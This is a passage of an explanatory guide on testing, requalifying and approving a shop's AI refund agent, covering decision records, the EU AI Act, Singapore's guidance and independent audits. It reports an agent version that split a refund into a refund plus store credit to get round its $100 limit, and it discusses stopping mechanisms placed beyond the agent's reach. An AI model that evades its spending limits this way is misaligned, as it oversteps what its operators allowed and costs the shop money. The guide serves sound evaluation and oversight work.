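| The required reliability, the cost of a review or the reviewers' success rate | Recalculate the result from trials it has already graded |
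| The success rule | Re-score the saved trajectories, if they contain everything the new rule needs |
| The agent, its tools, the policy it reads or the customers it serves | Rerun the trials |

If the shop changes its confidence threshold after seeing the held-out results, it needs new held-out cases to qualify the new one.

Suppose the shop cuts the return period in its refund policy from 30 days to 14. It then has to update the reference answers and rerun the trials. Re-scoring the saved trajectories isn't enough, because the agent reads the policy during each trial and those trajectories show what it did under the old one.

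If a store shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the agent's tests should add cases in which the customer returns an item after 15 to 30 days, because the correct answer changes for those. The tests also need orders placed before the change, which may still have the longer return period. For the first two weeks of the new policy, the store could require an employee to approve each of the agent's refusals.

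If the shop gives the agent a new tool that issues store credit, the shop should rerun all the trials, including those that don't call for credit, because the agent might now offer credit to customers who are owed money.

The agent could also use the new tool to get around the $100 limit if the limit covers only refunds. It could settle a $240 request by refunding $100 and issuing $140 in credit. The shop should test the two tools together, then require approval for every credit at first. Refunds can continue at their current stage if the agent still passes the other tests.

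When the shop switches to a new model, it has to repeat everything, including the tests for acting beyond instructions. GPT-6 Astra's results on such tests differed sharply from its predecessor's.

The review rule needs requalifying too. If the new model tends to state higher confidence, a threshold of 80% might send only a twentieth of its cases to review, compared with a fifth of the old model's. After requalifying the rule, the shop can run the new model in shadow mode while the old one keeps serving customers, and take the new model through the later stages if it does well.

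Under Utah's agreement, a system can change without this kind of check. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but the count of 250 patients doesn't restart when the system changes. By the time it acts alone, the system could be quite different from the one doctors reviewed. Mello similarly warns that a vendor may make significant changes after approval without the same scrutiny.

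Model suppliers and software teams may also change something without telling the shop. Running a small regression set every night would help the shop notice. Customers and fraudsters change their behavior too, so the shop should repeat the full test on recent chats every three months, and once more before the Christmas returns begin.

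## Recording the evidence and signing off

Someone has to approve the refund agent each time it moves to a new stage. That person probably didn't build the agent or run the tests, and may have only an hour to decide, so the shop should put the main evidence into a one-page decision record and attach the full results. If the agent pays a stranger six months later, the shop can use the record to check what the approver knew and whether the agent has changed since.

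### What the approver needs to see

The record should identify the exact version the team tested, including the model, the instructions, the tools and the refund policy. If the agent keeps a memory between chats, the record has to cover that too. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, points out that an agent that retains information over long periods may stop behaving as it did when its owner approved it (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

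The approver also needs the approved use and its limits, the criteria and the date the organization set them, and each result with its number of cases and confidence bound. The record should include failures of earlier versions and any trials the team excluded or reran. Without them, an approver can't tell how many attempts it took to get a clean result.

The results also depend on human oversight, so the record should state how many decisions employees will review and how well they are assumed to do it. It should list what would make the shop withdraw the agent and who can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers build the stopping mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't interfere with it. Before signing, the approver could ask somebody to switch off the payment tool during a test chat.

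### A checklist of ten questions

Huo and colleagues offer a deployment checklist that covers much of this evidence. Each of its ten questions leaves something for the shop to decide:

| Phase | What the checklist asks for | What the shop still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A searchable record of trajectories | How long to keep it, since disputes can arrive late |
| | The likely failures in this kind of work | Which failures are hard blocks |
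| | Measurable acceptance criteria | Every pass mark |
| | An end-to-end test in a copy of the live environment | How closely the copy must match |
| | Human oversight and a way to undo the release | Which decisions need approval, and how good the reviewers must be |
| Early deployment | Monitoring of trajectories, with alerts | How many false alarms employees can handle |
| | A way for users to report failures | How to find the failures nobody reports |
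| | Attempts to correct an agent that is failing | When it is safe to try again |
| Later | Lessons from past trajectories, fed back into the agent | When the changes make it a new version |
| | A report on how thorough the testing was | How much testing is enough |

The checklist has no thresholds, which is reasonable for a document meant for every kind of organisation. But a shop could answer yes to all ten questions and still have an agent it shouldn't release, because having acceptance criteria doesn't mean the agent meets them. The questions also don't cover who approves the release, or what happens if the agent meets four criteria and misses a fifth.

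Huo and colleagues recommend trying to correct a failing agent, for example by asking it to reflect and retry, before rolling back or calling in a person. If a refund agent retries after a payment timeout, it could pay the customer twice.

They also recommend updating the agent's instructions, memory or tools with lessons from its past work. Each update produces an agent that nobody has approved, and Huo and colleagues list who audits such changes as an open problem. The shop could collect the lessons and release them together as a new version, which would have to pass the tests again.

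### A decision record for the refund agent

Suppose employees have approved each of the refund agent's actions for four weeks, and the team now wants it to act alone for 5% of customers. The record might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Let the agent act alone for 5% of customers, except where the review rule requires approval |
| Version | Agent 2.4, with the model, instructions, refund policy and tool settings in the attached file; no memory between chats |
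| Use and limits | Refund requests by chat for website orders, up to $100 in total per order and $5,000 a day |
| Criteria | Fixed on June 1; final test began on June 8 |
| Earlier failures | Version 2.3 split a refund to avoid the limit; version 2.4 passed 60 new cases of this kind |
| Exceptions | The team reran six trials after a server failure |
| Oversight assumed | Employees review 20% of decisions before payment, and 94% of reviewed cases end correctly |
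| Withdrawal | One hard-block failure, or three wrong payments in the first 100 chats; any duty manager can switch off the payment tool |
| **Decision** | **Not approved to act alone; may continue with an employee approving every action** |
| Signed | Head of customer service, June 22 |

The final test had 739 trials: 300 random held-out cases, 299 impostors, and 140 cases that the agent should hand to an employee (20 for each of the shop's seven hand-over rules).

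| Criterion | Result | Bound (95% confidence unless stated) | Met? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No hard-block failures | 0 in 739 | Up to 1.0% of impostor cases | Yes |
| Agent and reviewers together at least 92% correct | 95.5% | At least 92.1% (90% confidence) | Yes |
| At least 95% of closing messages accurate | 297 of 300 (99.0%) | At least 97.4% | Yes |
| At most 10% needless hand-overs | 5 of 250 (2.0%) | Up to 4.2% | Yes |
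| At most 5% missed hand-overs | 13 of 140 (9.3%) | Up to 14.4% | **No** |

The agent decided 13 of the 140 cases that it should have handed over, which is too many. Twelve of these were among the 20 cases in which the refund policy was unclear, such as the return of a gift, and only one was among the other 120. The agent's average share of correct results across the last four criteria is 95.8%, and a manager who saw only that figure would probably approve the request.

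These cases make up about 1% of the shop's chats, so they barely affect the overall success rate. The team could reasonably argue for an exception, because in six weeks with 5% of customers, the agent would wrongly keep only about two such chats. But the shop wants the agent to handle every refund chat eventually, and it would then wrongly keep about six a week. If the shop thinks the 5% limit is too strict, it should change it before the next test and write down why.

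The team could also propose a narrower job that excludes gifts and other unclear cases. Without them, the rate of missed hand-overs would be 0.8%, with an upper bound of 3.9%, which would meet the criterion. This is probably the right solution, but the team chose it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested whether the shop's software can recognise an unclear case and send it to an employee. The shop should test this arrangement on 140 new cases and approve the request if the agent misses no more than two hand-overs and still meets the other criteria.

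Meanwhile, the agent can keep working under approval, because an employee sees each decision before it takes effect. The employees need to know about the weakness, and some of the mistakes the shop plants in their queue should involve gifts. If the agent had paid even one of the 299 impostors, the right decision would have been to refuse and send the agent back to the sandbox.

### What the EU AI Act requires

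European Union law also requires the providers of some agents to fix their criteria before testing, as the shop does. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose before putting it on the market or into service. A requirement that the lower 95% confidence bound be at least 92% would fit this wording.

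Article 9 doesn't set a threshold or require a confidence bound. It requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. A provider could therefore choose a low threshold, but would have to defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category. The rules for AI systems apply to them, and Article 9 covers an agent only if its use is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. High-risk uses also include AI built into certain regulated products.

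Examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show that whether a system is high-risk depends on its exact job. A system that recommends whether somebody should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk, even though an official makes the decision. So is a system that assesses a consumer's creditworthiness, which means the rules would probably cover the bank's loan-approval agent that Huo and colleagues describe. A chatbot that only helps the customer fill in the loan application would be outside this category.

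The refund agent is probably not high-risk either. None of the Commission's examples involves shop refunds, and the closest, a system that checks health-insurance claims and calculates the payment, is not classed as high-risk. But since August 2, 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people, so a shop in the EU should expect to tell customers that they are chatting with an AI.

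The high-risk rules for Annex III were also due to apply from that date, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them, taking effect on July 27. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Providers don't have to comply with Article 9 until those dates.

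### Guidance from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus includes a principle called validated deployment, which calls for release criteria that reflect how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its work is and what it can do. Bengio and colleagues extend the principle to updates and withdrawal, and argue that approval can't be a single decision.

They also divide the work among three parties. The agent's developer builds the test environments and grading methods. The organisation that uses the agent sets the criteria and decides how much independence to grant. An outside evaluator checks that the agent meets those criteria in realistic conditions. Under this division, the shop can't simply adopt the pass mark of the refund agent's developer.

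The Consensus has no legal force, and its contributors describe it as "not a policy document". Its principle of validated deployment sets no pass mark. Bengio and colleagues note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, calls for organisations to review minimum performance and risk thresholds as part of an explicit go/no-go decision.

Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, then releasing it gradually with continuous monitoring. Its summary of these tests gives no required scores.

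IMDA also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations regularly audit whether this oversight still works. The refund agent's record should therefore include the date of the last audit. The framework is still only guidance, though Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated it in May with new practices and case studies, including some on people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily.

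### When developers grade their own work

A developer that writes, runs and grades its own tests can get a flattering result without anybody lying. It might choose cases that suit the agent, or stop looking for faults in the grader once the score is high enough. The team may check the test for faults when a trial fails, but it has little reason to do so when a trial passes. The developer also earns money only if it releases the product.

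Using a model to do the checking may not solve this. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee their AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight as a result. A developer's own model may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits begin on January 1, 2028. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, these maximums equal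 about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits under the Illinois law as audits of the developer's compliance, as do Latham & Watkins. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* instead calls them "safety audits of frontier AI models". The law's duties include publishing safety practices and reporting serious incidents, so a developer with weak release criteria could probably pass the audit if it had published and followed them.

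The developer also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Audits are annual, so one can come long after a release, and OpenAI made three release decisions about versions of Astra in the autumn of 2026 alone. Still, auditing is the only one of the year's three main remedies with legal penalties, and an auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own rules.

**Embedded evaluators.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to do this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

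An embedded evaluator could see abandoned tests, late changes to the criteria and disagreements among staff that might not appear in a finished report. But the evaluator would depend on the company for access, and access alone wouldn't give them the power to stop a release. The scope of access also matters, as the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover the earlier warning signs. Before anyone relies on embedded evaluators, the companies should specify what the evaluators can see, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission.

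**The White House accord.** On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). The accord applies to more companies than the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a board committee could let safety staff raise concerns without going through the managers responsible for a launch. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that breaks it risks little more than damage to its reputation.

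### Who should make the final decision

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the final decision with the developer. It knows the model better than any outside evaluator and can respond to a new fault within hours. It also has to answer to customers, and perhaps to a court, if the release goes wrong. An evaluator with a veto would get more blame for a harmful release than credit for a useful one, so it might block releases too often.

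Confidentiality is another reason. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may contain information that shouldn't spread, and Bengio and colleagues note that commercial secrets can make it harder for companies to test how their agents interact.

These arguments are stronger against giving outsiders a veto than against letting them check the evidence and publish what they find. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included AISI's unfavourable results, so outsiders could see evidence against the release even though OpenAI alone had made the decision. The case for a veto is stronger for the most dangerous capabilities, because the people a bad decision would harm have no contract with the developer and no say in the release.

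The shop can get much of the benefit of an independent check at little cost. The engineers can run the tests, while someone in finance keeps the held-out cases and regrades a random sample of passes and failures. The head of customer service can then decide whether to deploy the agent, as long as their bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.
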